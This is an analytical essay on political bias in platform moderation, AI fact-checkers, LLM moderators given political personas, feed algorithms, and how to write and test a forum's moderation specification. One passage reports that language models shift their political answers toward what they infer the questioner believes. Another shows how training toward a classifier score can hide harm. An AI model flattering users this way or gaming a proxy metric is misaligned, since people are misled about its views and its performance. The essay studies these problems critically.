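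Posting volume does not explain why Republicans received more notes. Democrats wrote more than Republicans in a random sample of English-language posts. However, research by Petter Törnberg that Stray cites found that left-leaning users posted 5% less than right-leaning ones by 2024, but that difference is far too small to explain a ratio of 2.3 in notes.

Differences in how many people saw each post could skew the comparison. Contributors are more likely to see popular posts, so if X showed Republicans' posts to more people, those posts would attract more notes even if they were no more misleading. More views may also bring a note more of the ratings it needs to pass. Renault and colleagues adjusted for follower numbers and topic when they compared success rates, but not when they counted how many posts attracted notes. Helpful notes per million views would be a better measure.

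AI fact-checkers show a similar pattern. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made in 2025 to Perplexity and to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Grok did so even though Musk has accused fact-checkers of bias against Republicans. However, users chose which posts to check, and those from both parties chose Republicans' posts more often.

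The systems were also unreliable on single posts. When both checked the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. An average difference between parties may be real even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, but those errors can still be unfair to people whose accurate posts get bad ratings.

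### Is one side more toxic?

A rule against misinformation would probably have led to more sanctions for Republicans in these years, but the effect of a rule against toxicity is harder to predict. In *F\*\*\* You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) studied 261,501 posts about the 2024 US election and 2.4 million direct replies on X. They used an LLM to estimate the politics of each post and each person who replied, and Perspective to score the toxicity.

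The median score was 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.129 for Democratic-leaning ones. This difference is statistically significant because there are so many posts, but a random Republican-leaning post would score as more toxic than a random Democratic-leaning one only about 50.7% of the time. The medians are also a poor guide to moderation, because a filter with a threshold of 0.8 acts only on the highest-scoring posts, where the gap between the two sides could be larger or smaller.

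The differences were larger when people replied to opponents. On Democratic posts, a random Republican's reply was more toxic than a random Democrat's about 58% of the time. On Republican posts, the Democrat's reply was more toxic about 60% of the time. But Republicans wrote 756,671 replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote only 205,607 replies to Republican posts. If 5% of each group's replies broke a rule, a perfect filter would remove about 37,800 Republican replies and 10,300 Democratic ones. Republicans could then correctly complain that they had lost almost four times as many replies, and Democrats that they had received almost four times as much abuse, even though both sides broke the rule at the same rate.

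Research in other countries also has not clearly shown which side is ruder. Singh and colleagues cite a nine-country study by Falkenberg and others, which found that people are more toxic towards opponents than towards their own side, but with no consistent difference between left and right. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, used their own toxicity classifier to examine 89.6 million tweets from 43,151 US users. Users' position between left and right had little bearing on their toxicity. The best predictor was the toxicity of the accounts they interacted with.

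They also found that people who engaged with a wider range of political views tended to post more toxic content. A toxicity filter may therefore most affect people who argue with the other side, whichever side they are on. This would be a problem for a platform that wants more conversation between people who disagree politically.

All these comparisons depend on classifiers, which are known to make mistakes with dialects and identity terms. If a classifier wrongly labelled as toxic some slang that one party's supporters use more, those supporters would look more toxic than they are.

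### Giving a model a political persona

An LLM used for moderation may have political leanings that affect its verdicts. One way to study this is to tell the model to judge posts as a particular kind of person would. Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, gave 60 such personas to a model that reads both images and text. They chose the personas by having the model answer the Political Compass, a 62-question test that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. Fifteen personas came from each corner of the chart.

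Each persona then judged the same memes. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between those from different corners. The researchers concluded that political personas had little effect on judgments of hateful content.

A larger study by a team that included all three, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), tested six models, each with 400 personas chosen for their extreme positions. The personas hardly changed accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, classified 80.8% of text posts correctly without a persona and an average of 81.3% with one. But the personas did change how many posts the models flagged. Llama 3.1 70B with authoritarian-right personas flagged 31.5% of posts, and with libertarian-left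 personas it flagged 36.7%.

Accuracy can hide such a shift because it counts missed abuse and wrongful flags equally. The published rates imply roughly these results for Llama 3.1 70B on 10,000 posts:

| Personas | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 1,610 | 1,540 | 570 | 78.9% |
| Libertarian left | 1,820 | 1,850 | 360 | 77.9% |

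With the libertarian-left personas, the model flagged about 210 more hateful posts and about 310 more non-hateful ones. Although it flagged about 520 more posts in total, its accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

The researchers also tested 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset labelled as hateful. These are the shares that Llama 3.1 70B flagged for four of the groups:

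| Target of the abuse | With left-wing personas | With right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

The model was better at spotting abuse of its persona's own side, and so was Qwen2.5-32B. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not show this pattern. It flagged more posts when given a left-wing persona, whichever side the abuse targeted.

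The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The first used only one small model and mostly clear-cut memes. Civelli and colleagues tested that model again and still found a small gap in agreement, at 0.863 against 0.843. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B on political abuse, at 0.583 against 0.414. Political personas seem to matter most when a capable model judges content about politics.

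A platform is unlikely to tell its moderation model to think like an extreme partisan, so these experiments show what a prompt can do rather than what normally happens. The test on political abuse contained no legitimate criticism, so it can't show whether a left-wing persona makes a model wrongly flag conservative opinions, or the reverse. But the results suggest that editing a moderation prompt could make a model protect one party better than the other, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

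### Models without a persona

Most platforms would use a model without any political instructions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave political questionnaires to six models in this default state, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six scored left of centre. Their Political Compass scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

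The answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. When the prompt presented the questioner as a conservative Republican, the models' answers shifted to the right. This shift was eight times as large as the shift to the left for a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that the models already answer political questionnaires as if a progressive were asking. If so, the default scores partly reflect an adjustment to that presumed questioner.

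A questionnaire about taxes or abortion doesn't show how a model moderates. Some of the better evidence on moderation doesn't fit a simple left-wing bias. In Fasching and Lelkes's tests, for example, hateful sentences about Christians scored higher for hate than those about "woke people".

A direct test changes only the group that a sentence targets. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) runs this test on four current LLMs, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. It uses 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. The correct label for each template, hateful (325) or not hateful (96), is the same for every group.

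The method would also work for political parties, which are not among the seven groups. Suppose a researcher wrote 1,000 templates and tried each with "Republicans" and "Democrats". If the model flagged 40 sentences only in the Republican version and 38 only in the Democratic version, it would be inconsistent but show little political skew. If the numbers were 70 and 8, it would protect Republicans more than Democrats. Both cases have 78 changed verdicts, so the researcher has to report how many changed in each direction.

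Swapping names does not always work, because a sentence about the attack on the Capitol, for example, has no exact Democratic equivalent. The test also covers only comments about the parties, while many complaints concern posts by the parties' supporters, who may use different words, jokes and sources.

### The feed has a political lean too

A platform can remove more of one side's posts and still give that side more views. If it removes 5% of a party's posts but shows each remaining post to 10% more people, the party's total views rise by about 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). Conservatives who complain about suspensions and progressives who complain about the feed could therefore both be right about the same platform.

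The best evidence on the feed comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news media.

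People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all these attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Party identification did not change.

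Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people who tried the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off. A test that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss its lasting effects. However, only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from other users.

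The rightward lean predates Musk's ownership of Twitter. Twitter's own study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), found that the algorithm amplified posts by mainstream right politicians more than posts by mainstream left politicians in six of seven countries. However, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) used automated accounts that began by following different news sources, and found no strong or consistent political bias in the news feed.

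It is harder to say why an algorithm favours one side. Jacobin considers whether X drifted rightward because Musk adjusted the algorithm or because liberals left. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same users at the same time. Its results fit the idea that right-leaning accounts gained exposure because they posted more agitating content or received attention from Musk, not because of their politics as such. Musk's own account also received disproportionate exposure. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. It attributes the excess exposure of the political extremes partly to engagement and partly to unknown factors related to party.

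Engagement does not seem to fully explain the partisan skew on TikTok either. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with automated accounts, most of which first watched videos that favoured one party. Accounts trained on Republican videos then received about 11.5% more content matching their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for likes, comments, views and follower numbers. They could classify only videos with transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations, and could not tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the gap.

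A feed can show people more of the other side's posts without favouring that side's opinions. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research in which X's algorithm learned heavily from replies, although they made up under 7% of interactions. If Democrats reply angrily to right-wing posts, the algorithm may show them more such posts. That would increase the posts' reach but might make Democrats dislike Republicans more.

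### Did hate speech on X rise or fall?

After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he loosened its rules. The company reinstated thousands of banned accounts and began demoting hateful posts instead of removing them. Critics said hate speech rose, while Musk said it fell. Stray shows that both may have been right, because they counted different things.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
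| Posts with hateful terms per hour | Rose from 84 in the week before the purchase to 398 just after it, then dropped | Includes posts that quote or discuss the terms |
| Posts that Hickey and others classed as hateful | Up about 50%, until a sharp fall in summer 2023 | Shows how much people wrote, not how much others saw |
| Likes on those posts | Up 70% | Only a rough guide to views |
| Views of hate speech, according to Musk | Down by a third from the level before a spike in posts | X gave no definition or method |
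| Views of posts that X had labelled as hateful | 81% fewer than for an ordinary post | Covers only the posts that X found |
| Suspensions for hateful conduct | Fell from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024 | Depends on policy as well as behaviour |

The number of hateful posts can easily rise while views of them fall. If people write 50% more hateful posts but X shows each one to 60% fewer people, total views fall by 40% (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). An average user might then see less abuse, even though someone who searches for slurs would find X much worse.

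It is uncertain whether this happened. The analytics firm Sprinklr studied posts from early 2023 that contained one of about 300 slurs on Twitter's list, and found that toxic posts got only a third as many views as other posts. This supports Musk, but the rise in likes does not. Nor does another study, which found that antisemitic posts received as much engagement per post after the purchase as before. These studies cover different months and define hate differently. Stray concludes that people clearly wrote more hateful posts, at least for a time, but that only X can say whether people saw more of them.

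In 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported 300 hateful posts to X and found that 86% were still up a week later. But X's policy by then was to demote posts without removing them. To judge whether that policy worked, outsiders would need to know how many people saw each post before and after X demoted it.

Outsiders can in theory buy some of this information, but access to a sample of all posts starts at $42,000 a month. They can't buy a record of which posts X demoted or why. The European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act, including failing to give researchers the access the law requires.

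### What would settle the complaints

Conservatives who say that a platform wrongly removes their posts need evidence of how often it removes harmless ones. A platform could draw 1,000 random posts from supporters of each party, hide the authors' names, ask a politically balanced panel to apply the written rule, and compare the panel's verdicts with its system's. In the invented scenario where the system's errors differ between the sides, it would wrongly flag about 29 of side A's posts and 10 of side B's, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. None of the studies of suspensions or Community Notes measured how often harmless posts were wrongly flagged.

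Progressives who say that a platform leaves up abuse need evidence of abusive posts it failed to remove, which is harder to get because a random sample contains so few violations. The platform would have to add posts to the sample that users reported or other classifiers flagged. It should then break down the results by the target of the abuse as well as its author, because the persona experiments found the largest differences between targets.

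Showing that Musk or anyone else deliberately favours one side in the feed requires internal evidence: the ranking code, its change history, and logs that show whether particular accounts received special treatment. Stray guesses that user behaviour explains most of the right's advantage on X and that Musk is not biasing the algorithm, but says nobody outside the company can be sure. Even if Stray is right, progressives can still object to the result, because an algorithm that rewards anger will favour whichever side produces more of it, and the company knows this but keeps the algorithm.

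An audit can't settle a dispute about the rule itself. A balanced panel could show where the two sides disagree, if its members also said whether the platform *should* remove each post. If both sides want a post removed, the platform can defend its rule to everyone. If nearly all the Democrats on the panel want to remove a post and nearly all the Republicans want to keep it, the platform takes a side whether it removes the post or leaves it up.

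## Writing and checking an objective that people dispute

An audit can't determine which rule to use, so someone has to decide what the system is for, write that down, and revise the wording when it doesn't work.

### Who sets the objective

Often a company defines the objective alone, as Jigsaw did for toxicity and Bluesky does for rudeness. Bluesky's moderators label a post "rude" if it is impolite, crude or disrespectful "without constructive purpose", and its app hides such posts unless a user changes the setting. Bluesky (2026) reports that moderators applied this label about 295,000 times in 2025, always by hand. Bluesky doesn't explain in its published definition what makes a purpose constructive, so the moderators have to decide.

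Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 112 of these posts and judged only 51% of them harmful. The moderators may have been right about the rest, because nearly all the posts were replies and the researchers read them without the thread. A company definition gives everyone the same starting point and makes one organisation responsible for it. But users may not agree with the definition, and even two people applying it may interpret it differently.

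A company can also publish a draft policy and ask for comments. Bluesky spent six months of 2025 revising its guidelines and received more than 14,000 submissions. Users can now quote the guidelines back to the company, but Bluesky decided which suggestions to accept. The Berkman Klein Center's *Bluesky trust and safety is too important to be left to Bluesky* (2025) summarises Jonathan Bellack's proposal to move this work to an independent Community Standards Council. That would reduce the company's control, though somebody would still have to choose the council.

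People who write to a company about its rules are also unlikely to be typical users. The organisers of a citizens' panel can choose members who resemble the population, as Google DeepMind's team did for its virtual assembly of 200 people in the UK, which discussed public policy rather than moderation. OpenAI has tried a looser approach for its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, more than 1,000 users gave feedback in a pilot study.

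A representative panel can show what a cross-section of people accept after hearing each other's arguments, but it can't force a company to follow its advice. It may also give little protection to small groups, since a minority that makes up 1% of the population would have two members in an assembly of 200.

Communities can write their own definitions. Blacksky, a community for Black users on the same open network as Bluesky, has its own labels, including one for anti-Black harassment. Blacksky says these can change in response to members' input through an online assembly. In *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, marisa asks members to choose between automated moderation, a large group of peer moderators and a mixture of the two. People who receive the abuse therefore help to define it. However, Blacksky's labelling service can't delete anything from the network, and people who don't subscribe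 to it will still see the labelled posts. Members may also disagree about what counts as harassment.

Finally, each user can choose what they see. Since March 2024, Bluesky has let anyone run a labelling service, and subscribers decide whether to hide the labelled posts, show them with a warning or show them normally. The company's own example is a service that hides photos of spiders. Users could already choose from more than 40,000 custom feeds. Balduf (2024) calls this degree of choice a radical shift from the closed systems of the big platforms.

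This works well for differences of taste. One person can hide swearing and another can hide football, and neither has to persuade the other. But Bluesky (2024) says that everything in its own app must follow the company's guidelines, so anyone who rejects them has to use or build a different app. Governments have some influence too. Singh and colleagues counted 115 labels from Bluesky's special services for Germany, Turkey and Brazil, which users in those countries can't switch off.

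A personal filter also changes only what its owner sees. If neighbours spread a false rumour about a councillor, she can hide it from her own feed, but the whole town can still read it. Bluesky's *Moderation in a Public Commons* accepts that leaving safety to individuals burdens them too heavily, especially those most vulnerable to abuse. Somebody also has to run these services, and *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* (Keller, Husovec and Knodel, 2025) identifies costly work as an obstacle to such a system flourishing.

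A platform can combine these methods. It might set common rules for threats, let communities define the abuse aimed at them, and let each reader decide how to handle swearing. But a shared discussion still needs a default order, because many people will never change their settings.

### When the score replaces the goal

Whoever sets the goal usually needs a measurable proxy for it. In October 2025 Bluesky began testing a filter that hides replies behind an extra click if it classifies them as toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, unless the reader follows the author. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%, which Bluesky takes as evidence that people encounter much less toxicity.

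That is probably true, but people rarely report replies they haven't seen. Reports would also fall if the filter hid fair criticism that some readers found annoying. Checking this would require Bluesky to publish how often people who read the hidden replies agreed that they should be hidden.

The problem gets worse when developers use the same proxy to build a system and to test it. Language model developers have used Perspective for both. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate models. Google and DeepMind were among the organisations that reported using it to filter text.

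If Perspective wrongly scored harmless posts in African American English as toxic, the filter removed many of them, and the model had fewer examples of the dialect to learn from. Testing the model with Perspective could not reveal this loss, because Perspective scored those posts as toxic, so removing them looked like an improvement. Researchers also trained new toxicity classifiers on Perspective's scores and tested them against more of its scores, so a classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes did well on the test.

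A score can drift far from its target. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and people judge 50 of them toxic. A classifier flags 40 answers: 25 of the toxic ones and 15 harmless ones that mention gay people. The developer then trains the model until the classifier flags nothing.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the classifier flags | 40 | 0 |
| Answers that people judge toxic | 50 | 25 |
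| Harmless answers that the model has stopped giving | 0 | 15 |

The training halved the number of toxic answers, but the score makes it look as though it eliminated them. Part of the improvement in the score came from losing 15 harmless answers. A second classifier would help only if it made different mistakes. Detoxify might not help much because its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data. The safest check is to ask people to judge a sample of the answers, including ones that the classifier did not flag.

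Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study the tool after it closes. They recommend using these scores only for comparison with past work. A replacement trained to match them would also reproduce Perspective's errors.

### What people reward in an answer

A developer could instead let people's preferences define the target. To examine what this would reward, Kyrychenko and colleagues used more than 7,500 conversations between LLMs and people from 74 countries. At the start of each conversation, participants saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a 100-point scale. The researchers used Perspective to score the answers for toxicity and for Jigsaw's seven bridging attributes.

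The table shows what happened when the score for a quality was 10 percentage points higher and the other qualities stayed the same. The percentages follow from the published coefficients. The paper's figures differ (18% instead of 11% for reasoning and nuance, for example) because it divides the effect of a change from 0 to 1 by ten, even though effects on odds compound.

| Quality of the answer | Odds of getting the highest rating | Rating |
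|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +11% | +13% |
| Curiosity | +3% | −2% |
| Personal story | −4% | −6% |
| Toxicity | +8% | −6% |

People clearly preferred answers with reasoning and nuance and marked down those with personal stories, although Jigsaw counts all three as qualities that help to bridge divides. Answers that showed curiosity were slightly more likely to come first but received lower ratings. The same was true of toxic answers, although they were more likely to come first only in conversations about controversial subjects. Some people may have liked these answers a lot while others disliked them. Training a model on winning answers would therefore teach it something different from training it on ratings.

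People who thought it important for an AI to reflect their values gave more credit for curiosity and less for reasoning than others did.

These results don't show which comments a forum should promote, because people were rating answers from LLMs. A reader may object to a personal story from an LLM, which has no personal experiences, but value one from a neighbour. Perspective's nuance score also mostly reflects length, so some of the apparent preference for nuance may be a preference for longer answers. But the study does show the danger of combining several qualities into one score for "constructiveness". The weights decide which comments rank highest, and people don't agree enough about what is constructive to settle what the weights should be.

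### Ten requirements for a better measuring tool

Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective's failures to draw up requirements for whatever replaces it. The first five in the table are technical, and the other five concern how people should govern the tool.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record which versions of the model and data produced each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
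| Context | Consider who is speaking, whom they are addressing and what came before, or report that this information is missing |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Languages | Test each language separately and publish the results |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and outside any company's control, and don't let it grade models that it helped to train |
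| Transparency | Publish the model, the training data and the annotators' instructions and backgrounds |
| Legitimacy | Define the target with the communities it affects, and keep their disagreements visible |
| Accountability | Let outsiders audit the tool continuously, and publish their findings and the corrections |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving |

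A site can meet some of these requirements in an afternoon, by recording the version of its model and writing down what it is trying to measure. Yet Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity.

Others conflict with privacy. A tool that knows who is speaking to whom can distinguish a friendly use of a slur from an attack, but it needs personal information about both people. Publishing annotators' backgrounds helps outsiders trace a bias, but it can reveal who the annotators are. The seven people who labelled Jigsaw's benchmark all lived in one metropolitan area, so a colleague might recognise them from their ages, jobs and politics. Hartmann and colleagues faced a similar choice with their own archive, and published the scores and record numbers but not the texts.

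Funding may be the hardest problem. Language changes, so somebody has to keep testing and updating the tool, but research grants usually end after a few years. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they cite Dynabench as a precedent. This testing platform began inside Meta and moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit. The move shows that a company can hand over a tool without closing it, but not who would pay for a toxicity classifier in 18 languages.

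The requirements come from the failures of one tool, and nobody has yet built a system to test them. They also reflect the priorities of researchers more than those of moderators or people who receive abuse. A newspaper with two moderators could not meet all ten requirements. It should probably start with a clear purpose, a recorded version and tests in the languages its readers use.

### A specification for a city forum

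An LLM can work from fixed rules or from principles that come with reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, argues that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore generally favours judgment and explained principles, with firm rules for a few serious matters. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) also calls for good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, within the limits of human intent and oversight.

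Examples can help a model apply either kind of guidance, but only if they are difficult. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

A public forum needs some of both approaches. A stated purpose helps a model with unusual comments, while a definite rule gives authors something to cite when they appeal. Suppose the city opens a forum about the homeless shelter beside the primary school, and wants "constructive" comments shown first. Its specification might look like this:

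| Part | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help residents and councillors find information and arguments that could improve the decision about the shelter. |
| Definition | A comment is constructive if it (a) asks a question that somebody could answer, (b) proposes a specific change to the plan, or (c) gives a reason and supports it with a document, published figures or a link. |
| Exclusions | Tone, length, spelling and agreement with the council don't count for or against a comment. A comment that says or implies that a group of people is inferior never goes first. Separate rules cover removal. |
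| Whose judgments count | A panel of 40 residents, drawn by lot from equal numbers of supporters and opponents. At least eight have been homeless. |
| Disagreement | A comment goes first if at least half of the panellists on each side would find it constructive. If only one side would, it competes for every fourth place on the page, and the sides take turns. |
| Error tests | Every three months, the panel judges 800 comments. The share of useful comments that the system misses must not differ by more than 10 percentage points between the two sides, or between people who have been homeless and everyone else. |
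| Outcome measures | How many residents' questions the council answers, how many changes to the plan began in the forum, and how many people on each side say they could make their case. |
| Appeal | Authors can see which clause applied to their comment. If they object, a person decides within two days. |
| Version and review | The city publishes the specification, the prompt and the model's name. It repeats the tests after any change, and the specification expires after six months unless the city renews it. |

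The purpose doesn't require calm or warmth, so the furious resident's comment that calls the councillors clowns and demands an evening hearing qualifies under clause (b). The polite comment that homeless people are "happier among their own kind" also proposes a change, but the exclusions keep it from going first. The city should give the model both comments as examples because they are easy to misjudge.

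The panel can't read every comment, so a model has to predict its judgments, as in jury learning. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of the supporters on the panel but 30% of the opponents would find a comment constructive. The overall share is 55%, so a simple majority rule would put the comment first. Under the disagreement clause, it competes for one of the places reserved for disputed comments. Without those places, the forum might show mostly comments about parking, since few comments about the shelter itself would satisfy both sides.

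The council is also a party to this dispute. If its staff judged which comments could "improve the decision", they might favour those that supported the plan. An independent body, such as the city's ombudsman, should therefore choose the panel and hear appeals. That body has to work quickly. Half of Bluesky's "rude" labels arrived more than eight days after the post, and by then a council may have voted.

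The ombudsman should also check some decisions that nobody appealed, because people with a good case don't always appeal. Bluesky points out that less than 1% of its users appealed in 2025 and correctly concludes that most of its decisions stand without challenge, but some of those unchallenged decisions may still be wrong.

The outcome measures exclude the average constructiveness score because the forum could raise it just by changing the model. They are still proxies, since the council could answer 50 easy questions and ignore the one about fire safety. To learn whether the ranking helps, the city could use it in a random half of the threads, show comments in the other half chronologically, and have people read a sample of both.

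### How one clause fails

The tests have to show both whether the system follows the definition and whether the definition serves the purpose. The panel should therefore judge whether each comment meets the written definition and, separately, whether it could help improve the decision.

Suppose that after three months the panel judges 400 comments from supporters and 400 from opponents. The system agrees with the panel on how to apply the definition 94% of the time for both sides, which is a good result. But the panel also considers 400 of the 800 comments useful, and the system has missed 64 of them:

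| Authors | Useful comments | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the shelter | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Opponents of the shelter | 200 | 34 | 17% |
| People who have been homeless | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Everyone else | 340 | 37 | 11% |

The system would have passed a test for political skew alone, because the two sides differ by only two points. The gap between people who have been homeless and everyone else is 34 points. Sixty comments is a small sample, but chance would very rarely produce a difference this large.

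One of the missed comments reads, "I slept in my car with my son last winter. The shelter across town shuts its doors at nine, and the last bus gets there at half past." The commenter doesn't ask a question, propose a change or link to a document, so the comment fails every part of the definition. Yet it contains a fact that the council needs when it sets the opening hours. Using preference data like Kyrychenko's to fix the ranking might have made the problem worse by penalising personal stories.

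The city rewrites clause (c):

*Version 1.0:* gives a reason and supports it with a document, published figures or a link.

Under version 1.1, a constructive comment gives a reason or relevant information and supports it with a document, published figures, a link, or first-hand experience that includes a detail others could check.

The panel then judges 800 new comments, because testing the new clause on the old ones would show only that it fixes the cases that inspired it. Suppose the new sample has the same number of useful comments from each group as the old one. The system now misses 9 of the 60 from people who have been homeless (15%) and 36 of the other 340 (11%), a gap of about four points, which is within the limit of ten. With so few comments, the true gap could still be as large as 14 points, so the city should collect more before it relies on this result.

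The test requires knowing which authors have been homeless. The city could ask people to volunteer this information to an outside auditor, who would give the city only the totals and then delete the records. Some people will still decline, and their comments may differ from those of people who answer.

With the new clause, the system also promotes more comments that the panel finds unhelpful, 52 instead of 40. Some of these may be invented stories with a convincing street name. Given the stated purpose, this increase seems acceptable, since an unhelpful comment wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, while missing a helpful one could leave a family outside a locked door. But once people notice that stories with a time and a place are shown first, they have a reason to make them up, so the clause may fail the next test even though it passed this one.
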